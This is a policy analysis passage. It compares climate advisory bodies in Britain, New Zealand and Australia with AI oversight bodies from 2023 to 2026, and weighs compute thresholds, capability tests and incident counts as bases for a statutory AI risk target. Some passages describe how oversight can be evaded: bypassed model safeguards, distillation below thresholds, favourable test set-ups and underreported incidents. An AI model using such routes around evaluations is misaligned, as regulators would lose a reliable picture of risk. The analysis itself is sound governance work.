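*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined mentions of the Committee in the British Parliament from 2008 to 2018. Politicians from all the main parties cited it, usually as a trusted source of information or in support of stronger policies. This common reference point let members debate what to do without first arguing over whose figures to use. But the study measures how useful the Committee was in debate, not whether it changed votes, and politicians who quoted it may already have agreed with it.

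For *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (2021), the same three researchers interviewed more than thirty experts, including people from government, Parliament, business and campaign groups. Most thought the Act had made climate policy more predictable and better informed, and had helped to cut emissions from electricity generation, but they saw less progress in other sectors. Interviews can reveal motives that voting records don't, but many of these people had worked with the Act for years and had reasons to think it mattered. They also spoke before the Conservatives turned against it.

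*Advising national climate policy makers* (Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni, 2022) compared the Committee's recommendations with the government's replies between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23 percent of the recommendations, and only 2 percent in full.

This figure is surprisingly low, given that governments of both parties have adopted every budget at or very close to the level the Committee proposed. The most likely reason is that a cap starting in 12 years mostly constrains later governments, while acting on a recommendation to regulate boilers or tax flights angers voters now. The budget procedure therefore seems better at producing ambitious targets than at producing the policies to meet them, and an AI oversight regime that copied it would inherit this weakness.

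The acceptance rate may understate the Committee's influence, though. Ministers sometimes reject a proposal and adopt something similar two years later, or drop a bad idea because they expect the Committee to criticise it. The rate could also overstate its influence, because ministers can accept a recommendation in a written reply without carrying it out.

### How much of the fall in emissions the Act explains

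British emissions were about a fifth below their 1990 level when the Act passed and about half below it by the early 2020s. They fell by roughly 1.2 percent a year before the Act and about 3 percent a year after it. If the Act had caused the whole difference, it would be among the most successful environmental laws anywhere.

Other causes also contributed to the fall in emissions, including the financial crisis, which began in the same year as the Act. Most of the later reduction came from electricity, especially from closing coal plants. Coal produced about 40 percent of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal plant shut in September 2024. European air pollution rules forced some of the older plants to close, a British tax on carbon from power stations made the others less profitable, and gas and subsidised wind power took their place.

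The Act requires none of these measures. Ministers may have found the tax and the subsidies easier to adopt because they had a carbon budget to meet, which is roughly what the experts told Averchenkova and colleagues. Europe's pollution rules and the recession would have happened without the Act.

Germany cut its emissions by about 46 percent from 1990 to 2023, not far short of Britain, but had no framework climate law until 2019. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, because part of the German reduction came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification. Even so, it is hard to argue that large reductions require such a law.

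In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) used data from 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 to estimate how climate laws affected emissions, allowing for factors such as economic growth. They found that each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of national income by about 0.8 percent a year in its first three years and 1.8 percent after that, compared with what they would otherwise have been. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the fall of more than a third in British emissions since 2008. But the study averages over laws of every kind, many of them minor, and countries that pass more climate laws might have cut emissions anyway.

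The Act probably explains a modest share of the reduction, mostly by helping other policies to pass and survive. Its effect on whether the goal lasted is easier to see, because successive Conservative governments kept and tightened a target they could have repealed. Both effects will be harder to sustain in the next stage, because most of the remaining cuts involve people's homes, cars and farms, while closing a coal plant affects its owner and a few hundred workers.

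### New Zealand lowers its methane target

New Zealand reached this stage much earlier, because agriculture produces about half of its emissions, compared with roughly an eighth of Britain's.

New Zealand's Zero Carbon Act of November 2019 follows the British model, with a target for 2050, a series of emissions budgets, published plans and an independent Climate Change Commission. Ministers must explain when they depart from the Commission's advice. By 2050, methane from livestock and waste must fall 24 to 47 percent from its 2017 level, and other greenhouse gases must reach net zero. Every party voted for the law except ACT, a free-market party that then had one seat. The centre-right National Party, then in opposition, supported the law but thought the methane target too strict.

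New Zealand's law gives judges less power over the targets than British law does. A court can declare that the government has missed a target or a budget, but can't order a remedy.

National returned to power in late 2023 in a coalition with ACT and the nationalist party New Zealand First. The new government dropped plans to bring farms into the country's emissions trading scheme, so the policies to reduce methane weakened before the target did. In December 2024 the Commission recommended a stricter target of at least 35 to 47 percent. The government rejected this advice, and a year later parliament cut the target, previously at least 24 percent, to between 14 and 24 percent.

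Ministers had asked a separate panel of scientists how much New Zealand would have to cut its methane emissions to keep the warming they cause from rising above its 2017 level, and they based the new range on the panel's answer. Methane breaks down within about a dozen years, while much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. A country with a constant herd of cows therefore keeps a roughly constant amount of methane in the atmosphere, and a slow decline in emissions is enough to stop the warming from growing. The panel's answer was a cut of 14 to 24 percent, depending on how quickly the rest of the world reduces its emissions.

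The government also argued that a stricter target would damage the country's largest export industry and move production to less efficient farms abroad. It ruled out a tax on farm methane and said most of the cuts should come from new technology, such as treatments that make cows produce less of the gas.

The science behind the new range is sound, but it addresses a narrower question than the 2019 Act, which was meant to help limit global warming to 1.5°C. Cutting methane is one of the fastest ways to slow warming. A target of no additional warming allows the warming that a country's herds were already causing in 2017 to continue, which favours countries that had many cows then. At least for methane, the case for calling this a retreat is therefore much stronger than it was when Norway lowered its expected return. The net zero target for the other gases is still in the law.

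The duty to explain worked as intended but did not change the result. Ministers received the advice, published their reasons for rejecting it and went ahead. This was still useful to the public, because anyone could see how far apart the two ranges were. A duty to explain can deter a government that expects its reasons to look weak, but this government thought its reasons were good, and many of the farmers who vote for the governing parties agreed.

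In July 2026, a few months before a general election, the government introduced a bill to narrow the Commission's role. Ministers had already announced that they no longer wanted its advice on emissions reduction plans, and presented this as a way to simplify the system. The change has some merit, because the advice takes a lot of work to prepare and choosing between a subsidy and a regulation is a normal job for elected politicians. But it would weaken both the Commission and ministers' duty to explain their decisions, since they would have no advice to respond to.

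New Zealand's record also supports the view that founders in parliamentary systems can do little to bind a determined majority. The government took about two months to turn its announcement on methane into law. Parliament has a single chamber, so a later majority could restore the old target just as fast.

### What outlived Australia's carbon price

Australia went further than New Zealand and repealed its central climate policy, but several of the agencies created alongside it survived.

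Australia's Labor government began charging large companies for their emissions in July 2012. Tony Abbott, the leader of the conservative opposition, made a "pledge in blood" to repeal what he called a carbon tax, and won the election of September 2013. The Senate passed the repeal in July 2014 by 39 votes to 32.

The carbon price had lasted two years, too short a time for many companies to build a business around it. Labor had planned to turn it into a trading scheme in 2015, which might have given owners of valuable permits a reason to defend it. Labor had also tried to win over households by compensating them with tax cuts and higher benefits, but Abbott promised to let them keep most of this money after repeal. Policy feedback is a weak defence when a successor can remove a policy's cost and keep its benefits.

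Abbott also tried to abolish three agencies: the Climate Change Authority, which advised on targets; the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which lent to renewable projects; and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency. All three were established by acts of parliament, so he needed the Senate's consent to abolish them, and he lacked a majority there. The businessman Clive Palmer's small party held deciding Senate votes and agreed to end the carbon price but not the agencies. The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had no statute, and the government closed it within days of taking office. Its members continued their work as the Climate Council, a private organisation funded by donations.

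The contrast fits Lewis's finding that American agencies with a statute last longer than those without one. It is unusually clear because the same government wanted to close all four bodies at about the same time. The statutes protected the bodies that had them because Abbott's government did not control the Senate. With a majority in both houses, it could have repealed them.

The three agencies survived in different conditions. The finance corporation kept lending and could point to projects and repayments, which made it harder to portray as a waste of money. The Climate Change Authority lost most of its staff and several of its members, and for some years the government largely ignored its advice, so a count of surviving agencies in 2016 would have overstated its influence. But the Authority still existed when Labor returned to power in 2022, and the new government's climate law gave it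 the job of advising on national targets again.

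## What has happened to AI oversight bodies since 2023

Few AI oversight bodies have the statutory protection that saved three of Australia's climate agencies. Britain and the United States announced the oldest, their AI safety institutes, in November 2023, and each country has changed governing party once since then. Founding documents, press releases and agency web pages are good evidence of these bodies' names, leaders and powers, but much weaker evidence of how their staff spend their time.

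### Three names for an American centre

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set out the work that the US AI Safety Institute would do. The Department of Commerce announced the institute that week and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, give researchers places to test models, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. It had no power to demand a model or stop a release. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

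President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* treats this as proof that rules are brittle when they depend on a president's cooperation. The order did end quickly, but the institute it had founded stayed open because NIST already existed and could keep an office running without a presidential order. The institute's staff stayed, though Kelly left in February.

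The institute's purpose first really changed on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI kept voluntary testing agreements with developers but narrowed the tests to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was no longer tasked with authenticating AI-generated content. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems for backdoors and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

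Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to promoting innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The tests have continued, as MacKenzie's account suggests, but Carvao better describes their purpose. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, of which only one, supporting secure deployment, is close to the original purpose. The others are spreading AI through the economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

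The third name reflected a much smaller change. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Agencies across the government had to adopt the term. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes NASA officials hurrying to change their communications and digital systems. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's two name changes therefore reflect only one change in its stated goal.

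The centre's leaders have changed faster than its goals. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director in April 2026, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026), and ABC News reported that the government had fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, with no public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

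By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The centre has since resumed some publishing. On 24 November, about two weeks after news reports about the halt, it released the draft guidance described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to make a weapon. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. NIST's list of updates also includes new advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

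Advice on how to test is useful, but it doesn't tell the public how any particular model performed. NIST's pages name two model evaluations from 2026, both of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These fit the 2025 goals well, but we can't tell from them whether the centre would publish an unwelcome finding about an American company.

### Testing moves towards the security agencies

The centre's task list still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 Trump gave an important part of the classified work to other agencies. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".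 NIST's director is among the officials who must be consulted.

Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme. They finished in August but still hadn't published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

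The NSA has far more money and expertise in hacking than a small office at a standards agency, which is a good reason to put this work there. Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning which tests a model failed. But the centre can now lose much of its importance even if its mandate stays the same, and outsiders can't compare the NSA's results from year to year as they can with published tests.

The September announcement also included a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept to the accord.

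### Eighteen days without two models

The strongest use of government power over a frontier model so far came from a different part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, after a two-month limited release during which it briefed the government. That Friday evening, Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not readily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

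The government published neither its letter nor its reasons. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Someone who did so might use the models for cyberattacks. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review in which Anthropic worked with officials (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

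Commerce relied on export controls, which Congress had renewed in 2018. The controls cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

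Lawfare found the letter's legal basis plausible on its face, before the text was known. Harvard Law Review later found the provisions that Commerce had cited an odd fit. One concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military or intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic might also have been able to rely on an exception for widely distributed software.

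A bipartisan group of House members wrote on 18 June to demand the reasons for the decision and to ask whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026). Cybersecurity experts also criticized the decision, arguing that the government had set back defensive work without a compelling justification. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, said at a July hearing that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

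In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) accepts that the government had reasons to worry about powerful hacking tools. He objects that it acted alone and in secret, without published standards, and apparently against one company when its competitors might have had similar models. It was easy to be suspicious because in February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had named Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court had blocked him.

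None of this proves that the June order was a pretext. The government could have lifted it after 18 days because the company had fixed a real flaw or because the order had been an overreaction. The public can't tell which without knowing what level of risk makes a model unfit for release. When Lutnick sent the letter, officials were ten days into a 60-day period for setting a threshold for cyber capabilities, so there was probably no agreed standard to apply.

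The government could have published a general standard without telling attackers how to get around the model's safeguards. It could also have explained afterwards how the models had met that standard. It did neither, so other developers learned that Commerce could force a model offline, but not how to avoid this themselves.

The case also complicates the search for a strong oversight body, because the power to stop a release can lie elsewhere. Congress never gave CAISI that power, but a general export statute gave the commerce secretary something close to it. The secretary's power is durable because it rests on a statute rather than on any AI policy. A later secretary could use it to restrain a dangerous model or to punish a company that had offended the president.

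### Rules for the government's own AI

Guidance for federal agencies that use AI changed much less between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 in 2024, and Trump's replaced it with M-25-21 in 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda line by line.

The Biden and Trump policies both require extra safeguards for AI systems whose output is a principal basis for an important decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Biden's policy had separate categories for systems that affect people's rights and systems that affect safety, which Trump's merges into "high-impact AI". Under both, an agency must assess the likely effects of such a system, test it before use, get an independent review, train staff and have people oversee it.

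The assessment must now include costs and the signature of an official who accepts the risk, but other requirements are looser. Agencies can choose how often to reassess a system, whereas Biden's memorandum required continuous monitoring. The independent reviewer, who previously had to be the chief AI officer or an advisory board, can now be anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

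Most of the lost protections were for people the systems affect. Agencies no longer have to give the public notice in plain language or let people opt out, and the new text drops the specific duty to look for and reduce discrimination in advance. People harmed by a decision can still appeal. Small pilot projects are exempt from the full rules, and Langevin thinks agencies will find waivers easier to justify.

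One plausible reason for the continuity is that both administrations wanted agencies to use AI without embarrassing failures, and repeal would have left agencies without instructions. The old memorandum's procedures also served the new one's purpose quite well. As in Peterson's model, the assessment kept its form but its emphasis changed, in this case from preventing harm to weighing benefits against risks.

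A safeguard may have survived on paper through two administrations without many officials following it in either. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under major federal AI policies and found that nearly half of agencies had not published the required lists of their AI systems. In September and October 2025, most agencies published plans for following the new guidance, but the homeland security department and the agency that buys much of the government's technology have not disclosed how many waivers they have granted.

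### Britain changes one word

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding. Its stated aim was to keep rapid advances in AI from taking Britain and humanity by surprise. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election.

On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team in the institute to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute under the Conservatives, remained chair.

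The timing of the British change suggests some American influence. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But the change was fairly small, because the institute had studied cyber and biological risks from the start and continued to test models and publish results.

In December 2026 the institute still had no law establishing it. Labour's first legislative programme, in July 2024, had promised to look for a suitable law on the most powerful models, but none had passed. Ministers could therefore close or redirect the institute without asking Parliament, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. It had nevertheless survived a change of governing party and, in July 2026, another change of prime minister.

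Its budget and its usefulness to companies probably protect it for now. It has far more money than CAISSI, so it can hire specialists whom AI developers take seriously. Neither main party has campaigned to close it, so its survival has been tested less severely than that of the Australian climate agencies Abbott attacked.

### Brussels moves the dates

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with enforcement powers granted by legislation. The European Commission created it by an internal decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which entered into force that August, makes the Office responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

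The Act's duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, test models itself, order changes and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

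The timetable for other parts of the Act has been easier to change. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that helps choose job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards were late, and companies and several governments complained about the cost. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

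Some delay was reasonable, because companies can't easily comply with a rule before they know the technical standard. But the delay also gives opponents at least 16 more months to weaken rules that nobody has yet had to follow. Delay is one of the easier ways to retreat from a legislated goal, because every obligation stays in the text.

The dates for general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission's proposal would have given the AI Office more work, including supervising some systems that companies build on their own models. The Office has yet to face a hostile new Commission president, though, because Ursula von der Leyen has held the post since before the Office existed.

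### A network without the word "safety"

Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no treaty, powers or common budget.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. A sceptical government would find little to object to in such a dry name. The United States remained a member, and NIST's list of updates includes the network's later publication of key practices and open questions on measuring AI, as well as a joint study by the British institute and CAISI.

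The network's survival is modest evidence that technical cooperation can continue despite political disagreement. Cooperation costs little, since each government pays its own staff and gets the others' methods. The new name may have saved the network, but by agreeing only on how to measure models, its members have given up some ability to say which results are unacceptable.

### State laws under federal pressure

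California and New York have passed the first American statutes specifically for frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

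New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the weakening therefore happened before the law was in force, when developers could still bargain over its wording.

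Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump bypassed Congress with an order that directed the Justice Department to prepare lawsuits against state AI laws and sought to tie federal broadband money to states' AI policies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection against "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

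The administration's complaint has some merit, because a developer that sells one model across the country could face fifty sets of rules. But a president can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, three weeks after the order. In July, Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Federal pressure may have discouraged other states from legislating, but that would be hard to detect from the laws that survive.

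Neither state's law has yet gone through a change of governor. California's will in January 2027, when term limits force Newsom to leave office.

### What proved easy to change

The table compares each body or law before and after its main political or legal change. An arrow marks a change.

| Body or law | Legal basis | Name | Stated goal | Head or enforcer | Budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
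| US centre | Executive order, 2023 → Commerce Department's decision, 2025 | AI Safety Institute → CAISI, June 2025 → CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Safety and trust → security and US competitiveness | Kelly → Burns → Fall → Raman, acting | $10 million a year in 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary tests throughout |
| British institute | Ministers' decision throughout | AI Safety Institute → AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Avoiding surprise from AI → security and crime | Hogarth as chair before and after the renaming | £100 million at the start; about $80 million a year in 2026 | Voluntary tests throughout |
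| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024 → AI Act, August 2024 | Unchanged | Applying the AI Act | Lucilla Sioli, from 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget | Preparation → tests, orders and fines, August 2026 |
| International network | Agreement among members | Network of AI Safety Institutes → Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Shared work on safety → measurement | US chair → British coordinator | Members pay their own costs | None |
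| California, SB 53 | State statute, 2025 | Unchanged | Openness about catastrophic risks | Attorney general | Part of the state budget | Incident reports and fines, January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State statute, 2025, amended before taking effect | Unchanged | Openness about severe risks | Attorney general and an office in the financial regulator | Part of the regulator's budget | Incident reports and fines, from January 2027 |

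Names changed most easily. Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. These changes weren't independent, because the bodies work together and all had to deal with the same American government. Both institutes also narrowed their goals towards national security. The American institute's leaders were easy to replace, and one director lasted days, but the British institute kept its chair when it changed its name.

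The US institute's testing agreements with AI companies have lasted longer than any of its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and the work continued after the change of president. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Either side can end an agreement, so both must still see some benefit in it. The government gets early access to models, and companies get help from specialists who can draw on classified knowledge.

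Developers have even begun to defend the American centre. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This looks like early policy feedback, though a company may also prefer a small, friendly testing centre to a regulator that can fine it. Such support would help keep the centre open but would not necessarily make it stricter.

The evidence on technical staff is weaker. ABC News reported departures from the American centre, but the centre still assessed GLM-5.2 after the model's release in June and produced detailed draft guidance in November, which required people who know how to test models. It is harder to establish whether the same people have stayed since 2023, because a centre that had replaced them all could still publish under the same name.

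Statutes have been the most stable. No legislature has repealed any of these AI laws, and the EU's delay needed approval from both the Parliament and the member states, while renaming CAISI took only an announcement. But the comparison favours the statutes, because the European and Californian laws have not yet faced a new government that wanted to repeal them. CAISI did face a new government that wanted it gone, and it survived without a statute by doing work that government could use for its own purposes.

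## Whether AI risk can be governed by a statutory target

Europe, California and New York now require AI developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents, but none of their laws limits the total risk to the public. Britain's Climate Change Act sets a limit on total emissions. To set a similar limit for AI risk, lawmakers would need a quantity they could measure.

### What makes a carbon budget work

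Emissions have one agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, and scientists express amounts of other greenhouse gases in it too. Officials can estimate a country's total, and roughly how much comes from each source, using records of fuel use, industry and livestock. The problem also changes slowly, so a cap that Parliament approved in 2026 for the years 2038 to 2042 will still limit the same thing when it takes effect.

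A tonne of carbon dioxide from a cement works warms the planet as much as a tonne from cars, so a country can offset emissions from one by cutting emissions from the other. AI risks don't offset each other in this way. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for AI systems, with separate maximums for the data, the hardware and the model. The paper acknowledges that if regulators check only the total, unused budget in one part can offset an excess in another. But very clean training data would do little to offset the danger of a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

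*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an online guide from the Delegation Risk Framework, suggests that governments decide how much AI risk is acceptable overall and then divide it among sectors and companies, as they do with carbon. The main difficulty, which the guide identifies, is that AI risk is much harder to measure than physical emissions. Any AI target would therefore have to use a proxy for the risk or an estimate of it.

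### Training compute

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the easiest candidate to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute suits regulation because outsiders can detect and quantify it, governments can deny access to it, and few companies supply the chips. Developers, data centre operators and chipmakers hold records that a regulator could compare. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

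However, developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* every year, a model that once took *C* operations to train takes only *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about 3 for *g*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho makes a personal best guess of 10 and gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

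| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold too high after two years by a factor of | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 243 |
| 10 times | 100 | 100,000 |
| 50 times | 2,500 | 312.5 million |

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute have begun to worry people. If the compute needed to train an equally able model falls threefold each year, a developer could train one five years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations. Ho's best guess is a faster fall, which would cut the requirement to 10²¹. A threshold set twelve years ahead, as British carbon budgets are, would be too high by a factor of more than 500,000 even at the slower rate.

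These estimates are weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times by one method, which the paper calls quite unreliable. The rate may also depend on model size. Ho describes experiments in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Lawmakers therefore can't simply write a formula that lowers the threshold by the right amount each year.

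A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. The training compute of the largest language models grows about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows roughly 3,000-fold in five years. A threshold that once covered only the few most advanced models would eventually cover many ordinary ones, while missing smaller models with the ability that worried lawmakers.

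Developers could also stay below the threshold on purpose through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If the law counted only the small model's training compute, a developer could use a large model privately and sell the small one with no extra checks. Compute is still a useful way to decide which developers a regulator should examine, but probably only for a year or two at a time.

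### Scores on dangerous-capability tests

Tests come closer to what matters because they measure what a model can do. Government institutes already run them, and developers use the results in their safety policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these policies mostly use capability limits as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

A test can lose its value even faster than a compute threshold. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version by September 2026.

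The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. But scores were already rising quickly before then, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38 percent on the old version. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems behind that score, but its model did better on the other 20, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the rise.

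Models could approach the top score on a test of hacking or biology as quickly as they did on FrontierMath, which doesn't measure danger. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 percent on FrontierMath in July 2025, with a review after two years, the best model would have been near the top of the scale ten months before the review. The test would then no longer have distinguished a model slightly over the limit from a much more capable one. A regulator can switch to a harder test, as Epoch AI has done with a set of unsolved problems, but would learn little from the new scores about whether the old limit was stricter than the new one.

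An index that combines many tests might last longer. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But the index measures general ability, and a model can get much better at mathematics without getting much better at helping terrorists.

The result also depends on how the tester sets up the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar game-like tasks with one set-up, and 99.9 percent with another that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. According to noze, the same model's score on a hacking test fell from 100 percent to 39 percent when the testers removed vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. If the legal limit were 80 percent, the choice of test and set-up would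 determine whether the model exceeded it. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to choose the ones that give lower scores.

Companies can also choose what to compare a model with. Many now assess marginal risk, meaning how much risk a model adds to some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they use different baselines. If a rule lets each release add 10 percent to the previous one's risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without breaking it.

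A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would depend heavily on such measurements. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tentatively propose that the government control when developers may build AI above a given capability level, mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction. This would resemble a series of carbon budgets, with a schedule for capability instead of emissions. The schedule would need a capability scale that lasted longer than FrontierMath did.

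### Counts of serious incidents

A target based on incidents would have the advantage of measuring actual harm. Besides the reports that developers must already file, hospitals, insurers and the police could supply cases. A government might set a maximum number of incidents a year, or aim to halve the number within a decade.

The easiest way to meet such a target would be to report less. A company could avoid investigating, blame the user, or count one failure that affected a thousand customers as a single incident. A government that improved its reporting system would also see the number of reported incidents rise, even if AI had become safer. The count would need a denominator too, because twice as many incidents may only mean twice as much use. Airlines can divide accidents by flight-hours, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for AI that answers questions, writes software and runs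 errands.

The worst incidents are also too rare for a country to measure their risk by counting them. If the risk is the same every year, three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 63 percent. A country would need about three million years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone that the yearly probability was below one in a million.

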